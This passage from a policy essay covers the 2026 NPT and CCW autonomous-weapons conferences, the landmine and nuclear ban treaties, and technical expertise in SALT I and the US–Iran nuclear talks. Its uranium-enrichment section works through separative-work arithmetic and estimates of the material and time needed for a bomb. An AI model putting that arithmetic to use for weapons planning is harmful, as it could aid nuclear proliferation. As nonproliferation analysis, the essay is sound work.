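Ayewah's appointment is also relevant to the third premise, that one person would do better than the likely replacement. He got the post ahead of a more experienced Venezuelan because Africa had to have one of the chairs. When regional groups divide up such posts, the next candidate may be much weaker than in an open competition, so an unusually capable diplomat could make more difference. But few people can plan on getting such a job. States want a chair whom every side considers neutral. Bennett found that coming from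 a non-aligned country sometimes helps, although a record of fairness matters more.

### What the missing document costs

The 2026 failure did not remove any legal obligation, as Nakamitsu stressed, and inspections under the NPT continue. Viet's modest final draft would have encouraged better communication in a crisis and given other states one chance to question the nuclear powers about their reports. It no longer included wording on a successor to New START, on not using nuclear weapons first or on keeping humans in control of them. Adopting it probably would not have changed the size of any arsenal. The treaty also survived earlier conferences that ended without a declaration, in 1980, 1990 and 1995.

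But there had never been three failures in a row. Viet called the third "disastrous for this regime". Elbahtimy thinks people who say the treaty can do without these documents are comforting themselves, because much of its strength comes from governments' continued willingness to invest in it. This seems right, though nobody has measured how much a review document adds to that willingness.

The greater danger is probably that states without nuclear weapons will stop believing they can gain anything from the conferences. Until 1995 they could threaten to let the treaty lapse. Dhanapala's "nightmare" was that if the nuclear powers kept failing to disarm, these states would eventually use their remaining leverage and leave the treaty.

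## When one state can block an agreement

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted at the United Nations to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five voted against and nine abstained. Three weeks later, diplomats met in Geneva to decide whether to begin those negotiations. The meeting worked by consensus, so any member state could block a decision. The diplomats talked until early on Saturday 21 November and agreed on a mandate that leaves out the word "negotiate".

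The Geneva meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The CCW works through protocols, each covering one kind of weapon and binding only the states that join it. Members have adopted five, most recently in 2003. They have sometimes agreed on a ban by consensus. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, but only after the United States dropped its opposition.

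### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed these weapons for years, provisionally agreed on much the same definition in its *Rolling text* (2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

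In September 2026 the expert group defined autonomous weapons to exclude cases in which the people planning an attack choose the specific target and the time. The definition covers a drone that patrols an area and attacks anything its software classifies as a tank, but not a missile that homes in on a tank an officer has picked out.

This definition leaves out much military use of AI. *Killerroboter* (2026), an account of the conference in the Swiss newspaper WOZ, reports that American forces used AI to help select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. One target was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died. If officers decided on each target and when to strike it, the weapons they used fall outside the Geneva talks.

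Most autonomous weapons are also far from able to kill a large share of humanity. The more serious worry is that rival systems could react to each other faster than officials can step in, and so start or widen a war between great powers. That danger depends mainly on what the United States, Russia and China do.

### The proposals

By October the states that wanted binding rules had two plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028.

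The UN vote came six days later, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where a majority can pass a resolution. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained. The resolution asked CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". A year earlier, the General Assembly draft had only asked them to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations". An "instrument" could be a political declaration, so the 163 votes in favour were not all votes for a binding treaty.

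On 4 November the United States proposed a third plan. The plan was to spend five more years working on a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

### How the wording changed

The conference nearly failed to start. Russia objected to letting observers, such as the European Union, speak during debates, because the EU had often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted the segment to stop if any state complained that a speaker had broken this condition. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and that even the United States objected. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without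 an agenda because of the same dispute.

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the main conference too. From Tuesday, delegates discussed autonomous weapons in informal meetings closed to the public. CCW members had avoided a similar dispute the year before by keeping their annual meeting short. It lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

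At a reception on Monday evening, the Swiss adviser Reto Wollenmann showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph he had just written on his phone. It would allow negotiations and let states decide later whether the result should be legally or only politically binding. The colleague nodded, and Wollenmann went to show it to the American and Russian representatives. The states that wanted a treaty tried several stronger versions, but five days later the conference adopted one close to Wollenmann's.

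The table follows the account in Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative; "protocol" in brackets, with "instrument or instruments" as an alternative |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
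| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday, delegates had also qualified the purpose of the new rules, which would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add to it only "where necessary". The "framework protocol" that appeared on Friday afternoon was presumably meant to sound less demanding than an ordinary protocol. But the CCW is already a framework that contains protocols, and nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was.

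The 2:00 text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but it still said the instrument would impose prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which supports a treaty, and some of his sources are unnamed. His account of the result agrees with the official final document, as summarised in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The document does not use the word "negotiate", and it records that members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate"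 and accepted "elaborate", according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026). Neither he nor the final document named them. Løvold is therefore the main source for the claim that Russia was the last to hold out and for the order of the changes during the night. There is no public record to check his account of these against, because the dispute over observers had pushed the talks behind closed doors.

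### What the conference decided

The expert group must now write an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. It will also consider whether the law needs further development. It must then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether CCW members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet in Geneva on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and its chair will report progress to the members' annual meeting on 10–12 November. It will meet for ten more days in 2028 and deliver its report that year. Any recommendation needs consensus, so the United States or Russia can still block a protocol.

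The compromise kept Schialer's 2028 deadline, used the American figure of ten meeting days a year and left the question of legal force open. That question had been open for three years, because the group's 2023 mandate also told it to work without prejudging the nature of the instrument. The real advance is that the group now has to write the whole instrument, when previously it had to produce only "elements" of one.

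Dropping "protocol" probably matters more than replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate". In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. But in that case the Assembly had specified from the start that the committee would produce a convention.

The elements are modest. In September the expert group agreed that people who use these weapons should do so under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. It also agreed that responsibility can never pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles. The ICRC wanted two specific bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but was dropped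 before the final report.

### What each side wanted

Most governments at the conference argued that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The seven states behind the one-year plan said delegates should settle the remaining questions during negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion first.

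The United States replied that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. These are serious arguments, although both countries have an obvious interest in keeping weapons they are developing.

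Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry thought the result was progress. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry pointed out that the consensus rule had made a binding mandate impossible from the start, and that all the main military powers had still agreed to work on a text. Wollenmann told WOZ that this was one of the last negotiations on the laws of war in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the result "an empty agreement".

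### Why the majority gave way

As at the 1995 NPT conference, much depended on what would happen if the talks failed, but this time no vote would follow. Under a consensus rule, the strongest possible agreement is therefore the strongest one that the most reluctant state would accept rather than let the talks fail. Extra support for stronger rules affects the outcome only if it changes that state's mind. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. The later figure of 98 uses a slightly looser test, but even a real increase of a third would not have given the majority more power to decide.

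Failure would also have hurt the majority more than the United States and Russia. The expert group's mandate was running out, and Belgium had warned that ending without a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Those two states would have lost very little, since they could keep developing the weapons either way.

In theory, the majority could have improved its position by preparing to write a treaty somewhere else. The weekend before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to plan such a "parallel process". The two main precedents are the treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons.

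### The Ottawa landmine treaty

The Ottawa treaty also began with a disappointing CCW conference. In May 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. By then the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a large coalition coordinated by Jody Williams, had been collecting evidence and lobbying governments for four years.

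That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. No such treaty existed yet, and Axworthy had warned very few people, so the announcement shocked many of the diplomats. The Austrian diplomat Werner Ehrlich wrote the first draft, and a small group of mostly middle-sized countries organised meetings to revise it.

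These governments changed two rules. Only states that accepted the goal of a ban could take full part in the negotiations, and when delegates met in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute. The United States arrived late with several demands, including an exception for its mines in Korea. It could not block the text, and too few states supported its changes. The South African chair, Jacob Selebi, gave the Americans an extra day to look for a compromise, but they withdrew their proposals because they could be outvoted. The conference then adopted the treaty without a vote.

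In December, 122 countries signed the treaty. About 160 belong today, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, but the United States hardly used these mines for many years afterwards. This suggests that a ban can influence countries outside it, but American forces also had less need of mines in the wars they were fighting, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the treaty.

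The Mine Ban Treaty is weakest where countries most fear an invasion. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which is a member. By early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left, citing the Russian threat. They left in large part because Russia is not a member.

### The nuclear ban treaty

The campaign for a nuclear ban followed a similar plan against much stronger opposition. From 2013, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, which moved the discussion away from deterrence. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt organised the third, in Vienna. There Austria pledged to work for a ban, and more than 120 states later endorsed the pledge. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, led by Beatrice Fihn, lobbied governments alongside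 the three states.

In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiations under its own rules, which allow decisions by a two-thirds majority. Elayne Whyte of Costa Rica presided over the negotiations, and no nuclear-armed state took part. On 7 July 2017, after only about four weeks of formal talks, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it because the treaty conflicted with its NATO membership, and Singapore abstained.

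The treaty bans developing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. More than 70 countries have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has, and there is no good evidence that any government has given up a warhead because of it. Nearly all its members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT, so Downs and colleagues' objection to shallow agreements applies especially strongly. Supporters reply that the treaty is meant to make nuclear weapons less acceptable over decades. That may happen, but so far the people who doubt it have better evidence.

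Both treaties show that diplomats from middle-sized countries can start a negotiation that the great powers oppose. Axworthy and Kmentt could do so partly because their governments agreed with them. An American or Russian diplomat with the same views would have had instructions to stay away.

### Weak rules with the main powers, or strong rules without them

Governments faced almost exactly this choice over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2008 a group led by Norway produced a ban outside the CCW. Three years later the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. It argued that the countries outside the Norwegian treaty held most of the world's stockpile, so even a partial limit on those countries would remove many weapons. About 50 states that wanted a stronger ban used the consensus rule to block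 the protocol, mainly because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look legitimate.

The Americans' argument was reasonable, since a partial limit on the countries that hold most of the stockpiles of a weapon can do more than a complete ban among countries that hold few. But the argument depends on the weak rules limiting something. The 2011 protocol would have required states to give up particular munitions, while the text adopted in Geneva in 2026 doesn't yet require them to give up any.

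Autonomous weapons, like mines, are cheap enough for many countries to build, so a treaty among willing states could restrain some users and suppliers. But the main powers seem to regard them as important to future wars, as they do nuclear weapons, and are unlikely to give them up just because other countries disapprove. Compliance would also be hard to check, because software may be the only difference between a drone with a human pilot and one without.

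In 2024 Japan's government gave a practical reason to stay in the CCW, saying that effective rules need the agreement of all the countries concerned, including those with the most advanced technology. As 日本時事新聞 points out, a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but not those neighbours. Some of the 163 governments that voted for negotiations in October would probably hesitate to join such a treaty. Of the 122 that voted for the nuclear ban, many took years to join and some still have not.

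The better route depends on which harm matters most. A strong treaty without the great powers is probably worth more for protecting civilians in wars between smaller countries, and its supporters could begin writing it now. But it would do little to prevent a war between great powers that machines help to start. Even a modest agreement among those powers, such as one to keep a person in control of certain attacks, could do much more to prevent such a war, though they have not accepted any such limit in the CCW. The states that want a treaty can pursue both routes, and the expert group's recommendation in 2028 is a natural time to decide whether the CCW is still worth the effort.

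## Technical knowledge in talks between adversaries

The embassy studies suggest that diplomats matter less when the president is paying attention. If so, an able negotiator should make little difference to nuclear talks with an adversary. Technical experts may be an exception, because even a president who makes every decision needs someone to explain what the other side has offered. Three negotiations give some idea of how much this expertise matters: the US–Soviet missile talks of 1969–72, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the talks with Iran that ended in war in February 2026.

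### What an expert does in the room

President Trump's demand that Iran accept "zero enrichment" of uranium could mean several things, Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official who took part in talks with Iran from 2009 to 2013, told Time (Wang, 2026, *'It's Not Working'*). Iran might have to stop enriching, or also dismantle its equipment, or also export or dilute the uranium it had already enriched. An expert can tell a president which of these an offer covers and what the offer would still allow the other side to do.

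Experts can also find trades. If they know which parts of a programme are dangerous, they can let the other government keep the parts that matter only for its pride or budget.

Diplomats with technical knowledge can also write limits that inspectors can check. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, blames vague wording for the collapse of two early agreements between Iran and Britain, France and Germany. In 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment activities. Iran thought this still allowed it to make centrifuge parts and the gas to feed centrifuges, but the Europeans did not. In 2004 Iran promised "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean a permanent end to enrichment, but Iran did not. Each agreement failed within about a year. Precise wording might not have saved the agreements, since the governments disagreed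 about substance and might have signed nothing, but it would have exposed the disagreement sooner.

### How uranium enrichment works

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that easily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms outwards. Each machine separates the two kinds only a little, so engineers connect many of them in a "cascade".

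Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and the 2015 deal limited Iran to 3.67 per cent. Some research reactors, including one in Tehran that makes medical isotopes, use 20 per cent. Uranium at 60 per cent has very few civilian uses, and 90 per cent is the usual level for weapons.

Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent uranium-235, even though that level looks much closer to natural uranium than to the 90 per cent used in a bomb. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. To reach 20 per cent, engineers must remove 965 of the uranium-238 atoms. To reach 90 per cent, they need to remove only about 27 more.

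Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Turning *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste takes

$$W = P\,V(p) + T\,V(t) - F\,V(f), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where *p*, *t* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The table applies this to 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, a common estimate of what one bomb requires. It assumes that the final waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 and that engineers reuse richer waste from later steps.

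| Starting level | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work remaining (units) | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 5,500 kg | 4,800 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 750 kg | 1,300 | 73% |
| 20% | 116 kg | 390 | 92% |
| 60% | 38 kg | 100 | 98% |

How soon a country could make enough material for a bomb depends on the enrichment level and size of its uranium stock, and on the number and quality of its centrifuges. A negotiator who looks only at the enrichment level can badly misjudge an offer.

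### SALT I and the submarine missiles

In November 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union opened the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, which included Paul Nitze and the physicist Harold Brown. By early 1971 the talks were stuck, because the Soviets wanted to limit only missile defences and the Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles as well.

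Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, began negotiating on the problem through a back channel, meaning private talks that bypassed the official delegations. He met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without telling Smith. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work on a treaty limiting missile defences and agree on some offensive limits alongside it. Smith learned of the bargain the day before the announcement, and wrote bitterly about it in his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980).

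The back channel broke the deadlock because the Soviets knew Kissinger could speak for Nixon. The formula wasn't technically difficult, and the delegations could probably have thought of it, but neither had the authority to offer it.

Kissinger had been careless about submarines, though. When Dobrynin asked whether the freeze on offensive missiles would cover those on submarines, Kissinger indicated that Washington could accept either answer. The Soviet Union was then building missile submarines quickly, while the United States was building none. The Pentagon insisted that the freeze cover submarine missiles, so American negotiators had to try to get the Soviets to accept a term that Kissinger had treated as optional.

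Kissinger settled the limits on submarine missiles on a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972. The final terms allowed the Soviets up to 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles, if they scrapped some older missiles, and the Americans 44 submarines with 710. Smith objected that the Soviet ceiling was too high to restrain much. The wording also left a gap over missiles on old diesel submarines, which Kissinger and Dobrynin had to close with a private clarification after the signing.

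Meanwhile, the delegation worked out the details of the missile defence treaty, including limits on radars that could guide interceptors. The treaty lasted 30 years. The comparison is a little unfair to Kissinger, because both governments wanted to limit missile defences, but neither wanted to give up many offensive missiles. Still, the trouble over submarines looks like a mistake that Smith's team could have prevented if Kissinger had consulted it.

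### The 2015 nuclear deal

The Obama administration also used a back channel. In 2013 William Burns, a career diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, an adviser to the vice president, met Iranian officials secretly in Oman. Unlike Kissinger, they had nuclear specialists with them. The negotiations then moved into formal talks between Iran and six powers, and the secret meetings helped produce an interim agreement that November.

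By early 2015 the diplomats were struggling with the technical limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran brought in Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, and the United States sent its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz. Salehi had a doctorate in nuclear engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Moniz had taught physics. The two men negotiated these limits while the foreign ministers handled sanctions and politics.

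Their teams resolved a dispute over a reactor that Iran was building at Arak. As designed, it could have produced enough plutonium, the other material used in nuclear weapons, for one or two bombs a year. Western governments wanted Iran to abandon the design, but Iran refused to give up a reactor it had spent years building. Salehi had suggested in 2014 changing the reactor so that it made less plutonium, and the experts worked out how. A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The new design had half the power and used fuel enriched to 3.67 per cent, so it needed much less uranium-238. Iran kept a research reactor, but one that would produce far less plutonium, of a kind poorly suited to weapons.

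The limits on enrichment also depended on each other. Iran could enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which together do roughly 4,500 units of work a year, and keep about 200 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 per cent. By the arithmetic above, Iran would have needed about ten months to make enough material for a bomb. It would have needed much less time if its centrifuges had been capped but its stock had not.

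The final agreement was 159 pages long. In 2018 the US director of national intelligence assessed that Iran was complying, and Acton notes that Trump withdrew three months later. Experts had made the agreement work but could not protect it from a president who disliked it. They also can't take all the credit for reaching it, since Obama wanted a deal and sanctions were hurting Iran.

### Geneva, February 2026

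Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Oman's foreign minister, who mediated, reported "substantial progress" and expected technical talks the following week. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

The most detailed criticism of the American negotiators comes from Kelsey Davenport, who directs nonproliferation policy at the Arms Control Association. The association promotes arms control and called the war "misbegotten" in *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), so it was unlikely to judge the negotiators favorably. But Davenport's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026) is based on recordings and transcripts of two briefings that Witkoff gave to reporters, and many of the errors it identifies are easy to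 check against inspectors' reports.

Officials told Davenport that Iran had offered to stop enriching uranium for several years and then enrich up to 20 per cent for a set of planned research reactors. It would keep no stock of enriched gas and would accept broad oversight by IAEA inspectors. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

Witkoff dismissed much of this because he thought the Tehran research reactor was a cover for stockpiling. The reactor's fuel contained 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, about a seven- or eight-year supply. IAEA inspectors had reported this publicly. The amount is less than half of what one bomb would need. Iran would also have had to turn the solid fuel back into gas first, and Israel had destroyed its plant for doing that. Witkoff also said that enrichment took place at the reactor, which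 it did not. He said inspectors had been unable to work in Iran since the bombing of June 2025, but they had inspected the reactor site in December.

Witkoff also offered Iran free reactor fuel for life, and took its refusal as proof that it wanted a bomb. Davenport points out that Iran had claimed a right to enrich for years and had little reason to rely on fuel from a government that had abandoned the 2015 deal. American fuel would also have required a formal cooperation agreement, which Congress could have blocked. Witkoff said that Iran had been testing for weapons since 2003, but the IAEA had found no credible evidence of such work after 2009. He also called three sites "industrial reactors", though they included the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

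The administration gave a very different account. Its officials said that the Iranians had let them read a seven-page plan but would not leave a copy, according to *Iran's Secret Nuclear Plan* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. They said that, by the IAEA's assessment, the plan would have given Iran about five times the enrichment capacity that the 2015 deal allowed. They also said that Iran refused to discuss its missiles, and described its conduct as "games tricks stall tactics". According to the Washington Examiner's *Witkoff says Iran boasted it had enough enriched fuel*, Witkoff told Fox News that the Iranians had opened an earlier meeting by claiming an "inalienable right" to enrich and boasting that they had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for 11 bombs.

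Some of this holds up well. Iran's plan reportedly included up to 30 cascades of its IR-6 centrifuges. By common estimates, a cascade has about 170 machines and each does about five units of work a year, so 30 cascades would do about 25,000 units a year, five to six times the capacity allowed in 2015. Eleven bombs is also about right for the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that the IAEA estimated Iran had in June 2025.

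Witkoff also claimed that enriching to 20 per cent would cut two months from the time needed to make a bomb's worth of material. Davenport could not see where the figure came from, but it is plausible, because the planned centrifuges would take about ten weeks from natural uranium and about six days from a large enough stock at 20 per cent. Witkoff seems to have missed that Iran had offered not to keep such a stock.

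Other numbers were wrong or misleading. Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’* reports that Witkoff told Fox that Iran had 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. The IAEA's figure was 184 kilograms. Officials also said that Iran could enrich its 60 per cent uranium to 90 per cent in a week. That would be possible with enough working centrifuges, but the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified in March that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it.

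It is harder to judge whether Iran was stalling. Delay would have helped it avoid an attack, and it had asked for a very large programme. On the day of the talks, two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, took much the same view as the administration. In *Negotiations Between U.S. and Iran Fail To Yield Conclusive Result* (2026), one called the two sides "light-years apart", and the other said that Iran could simply import medical isotopes. The technical talks would have been an easy way to find out whether Iran was stalling, but the strikes began two days before those talks were due. Experts could have asked when Iran would dilute its uranium, where inspectors could go and how many centrifuges would run in each year, and a government that is only stalling tends to avoid such questions.

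### Whether the errors led to war

Better negotiators would have prevented the war only if the envoys misunderstood the offer, they passed their misunderstanding on to Trump, and he was willing to decide differently.

The first of these is very likely. Witkoff made most of the recorded errors after the strikes, when he was defending a decision to reporters, and people often speak loosely in such briefings. But other evidence suggests that he and Kushner were unprepared. Wang reports that unnamed Iranian sources told the news outlet Amwaj that Araghchi had repeatedly explained to Witkoff the difference between an enrichment plant and a reactor. An American who had handled the Iran file at the White House told The New Yorker he was appalled by how little the two had prepared for Geneva, according to Raw Story's *'Total malpractice'* (2026).

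The second is plausible. The delegation briefed Trump after the meeting, i24NEWS reported, and fewer people were around to correct what it told him. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports that Trump had cut back the National Security Council staff, which left fewer experts shaping policy on Iran. On 4 March Trump said that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. He could have got that idea from his envoys, but nobody has published a record of what they told him.

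The third is the weakest. Davenport concedes that Trump had probably chosen war by the end of the Geneva talks, and that probably only complete Iranian surrender would have stopped it. The United States had assembled its largest force in the region in decades. Before the war, Kushner was telling people that Trump wanted either a "big deal" or a "big war", according to a former State Department official quoted in Raw Story's *'Big deal' or 'big war'* (2026). Trump also received explicit, accurate warnings about attacking and went ahead anyway.

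A better team in Geneva therefore probably would not have prevented the war, though it might have had more of a chance earlier, when American demands kept shifting. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, U.S. Begin Nuclear Talks* recorded Witkoff saying in April 2025 that Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent. By February 2026 Washington was reportedly demanding a permanent end to enrichment, but Witkoff later described an offer of ten years without enrichment, with the United States paying for fuel. Days before the Geneva talks, Trump was considering "token" enrichment, according to reports collected in JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Talks Update* (2026). Experienced diplomats could at least have pressed for one position and made sure that Iran knew how little time it had.

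### The talks after the war began

Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, and Vice President JD Vance joined Witkoff and Kushner for talks in Islamabad. The Americans asked Iran to stop enriching for 20 years and send its highly enriched uranium abroad. Iran offered to pause enrichment for less than ten years and dilute the uranium under supervision.

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum to end the war. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the two governments gave themselves 60 days to reach a nuclear deal and agreed that Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its stockpile on site under IAEA supervision. After months of war, Washington accepted as a starting point terms very close to those Araghchi says Iran had offered in Geneva.

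Acton warned the next day that the memorandum repeated the mistakes of 2003 and 2004. Iran had promised to keep the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, but nobody had defined that term. Iran might, for example, dig out buried uranium and call it an environmental clean-up. An unnamed American official responded to such criticism by saying that the two sides' understandings mattered more than the document.

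The memorandum failed mainly for reasons other than its wording. Both sides broke the ceasefire. They communicated through Pakistan and Qatar but spent little time on nuclear questions, and the 60 days ran out on 17 August (Arms Control Association, *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*, 2026). In September, Iran proposed reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, and starting nuclear talks. Washington accepted some of Iran's seven conditions, but in October a senior Iranian official called this response "INADEQUATE" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls*, 2026).

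Vance then wrote to Tehran to propose direct talks. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that on 12 November Trump announced that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. It also reports that the next day the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, described regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep its most enriched uranium, and asked for access to check the stock. There was still no nuclear agreement when Araghchi said, in remarks reported on 6 December, that "the path of diplomacy is not closed" but that Washington must first meet Iran's demands or take steps to build trust, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

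### The case for envoys

An envoy who has the leader's trust can make a promise that the other side believes. Nitze knew far more about missiles than Witkoff knows about uranium, but he could not get his own government to accept the deal he sketched on a walk in the woods. Kissinger could win his government's support, and perhaps Kushner can too. MacDonald's finding that personal ties between ambassadors and the president were associated with fewer crises also suggests that the leader's trust matters. Trusted envoys can also move quickly and keep secrets, which helps when an early leak would let opponents at home block a compromise.

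The White House defends Witkoff and Kushner by crediting them with ending the war between Israel and Hamas and bringing home detained Americans. Aaron David Miller, who worked on Middle East negotiations under six secretaries of state, told Wang that good negotiators need not be diplomats, citing Kissinger and James Baker. But he gave Witkoff and Kushner an F, pointing to their failed talks between Russia and Ukraine and stalled talks between Israel and Hamas. He thought they had not convinced either side that a good deal was urgent and within reach.

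But an envoy's authority comes from the leader, who can withdraw it. Vance lost his role in the Iran talks through a social media post, two weeks after Araghchi had called his letter positive. When an envoy works alone, few others know what was said, so successors may have to reconstruct the bargain from the other side's account. Trust can also make technical errors more dangerous, because a leader has less reason to check what a friend reports.

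Governments can send negotiating teams that have both trust and technical knowledge. Moniz had both himself, and Burns and Sullivan had specialists with them when they opened a secret channel in 2013. The IAEA apparently helped the Americans assess Iran's plan in February 2026, so Witkoff and Kushner had access to some expert advice. But they seem to have lacked someone on their own team who could explain the offer before they judged it. Adding a nuclear physicist and an experienced Iran negotiator would have cost almost nothing compared with a war, so it would have been worthwhile even if the chance of changing Trump's mind was small.

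## Stopping the spread of weapons and technology

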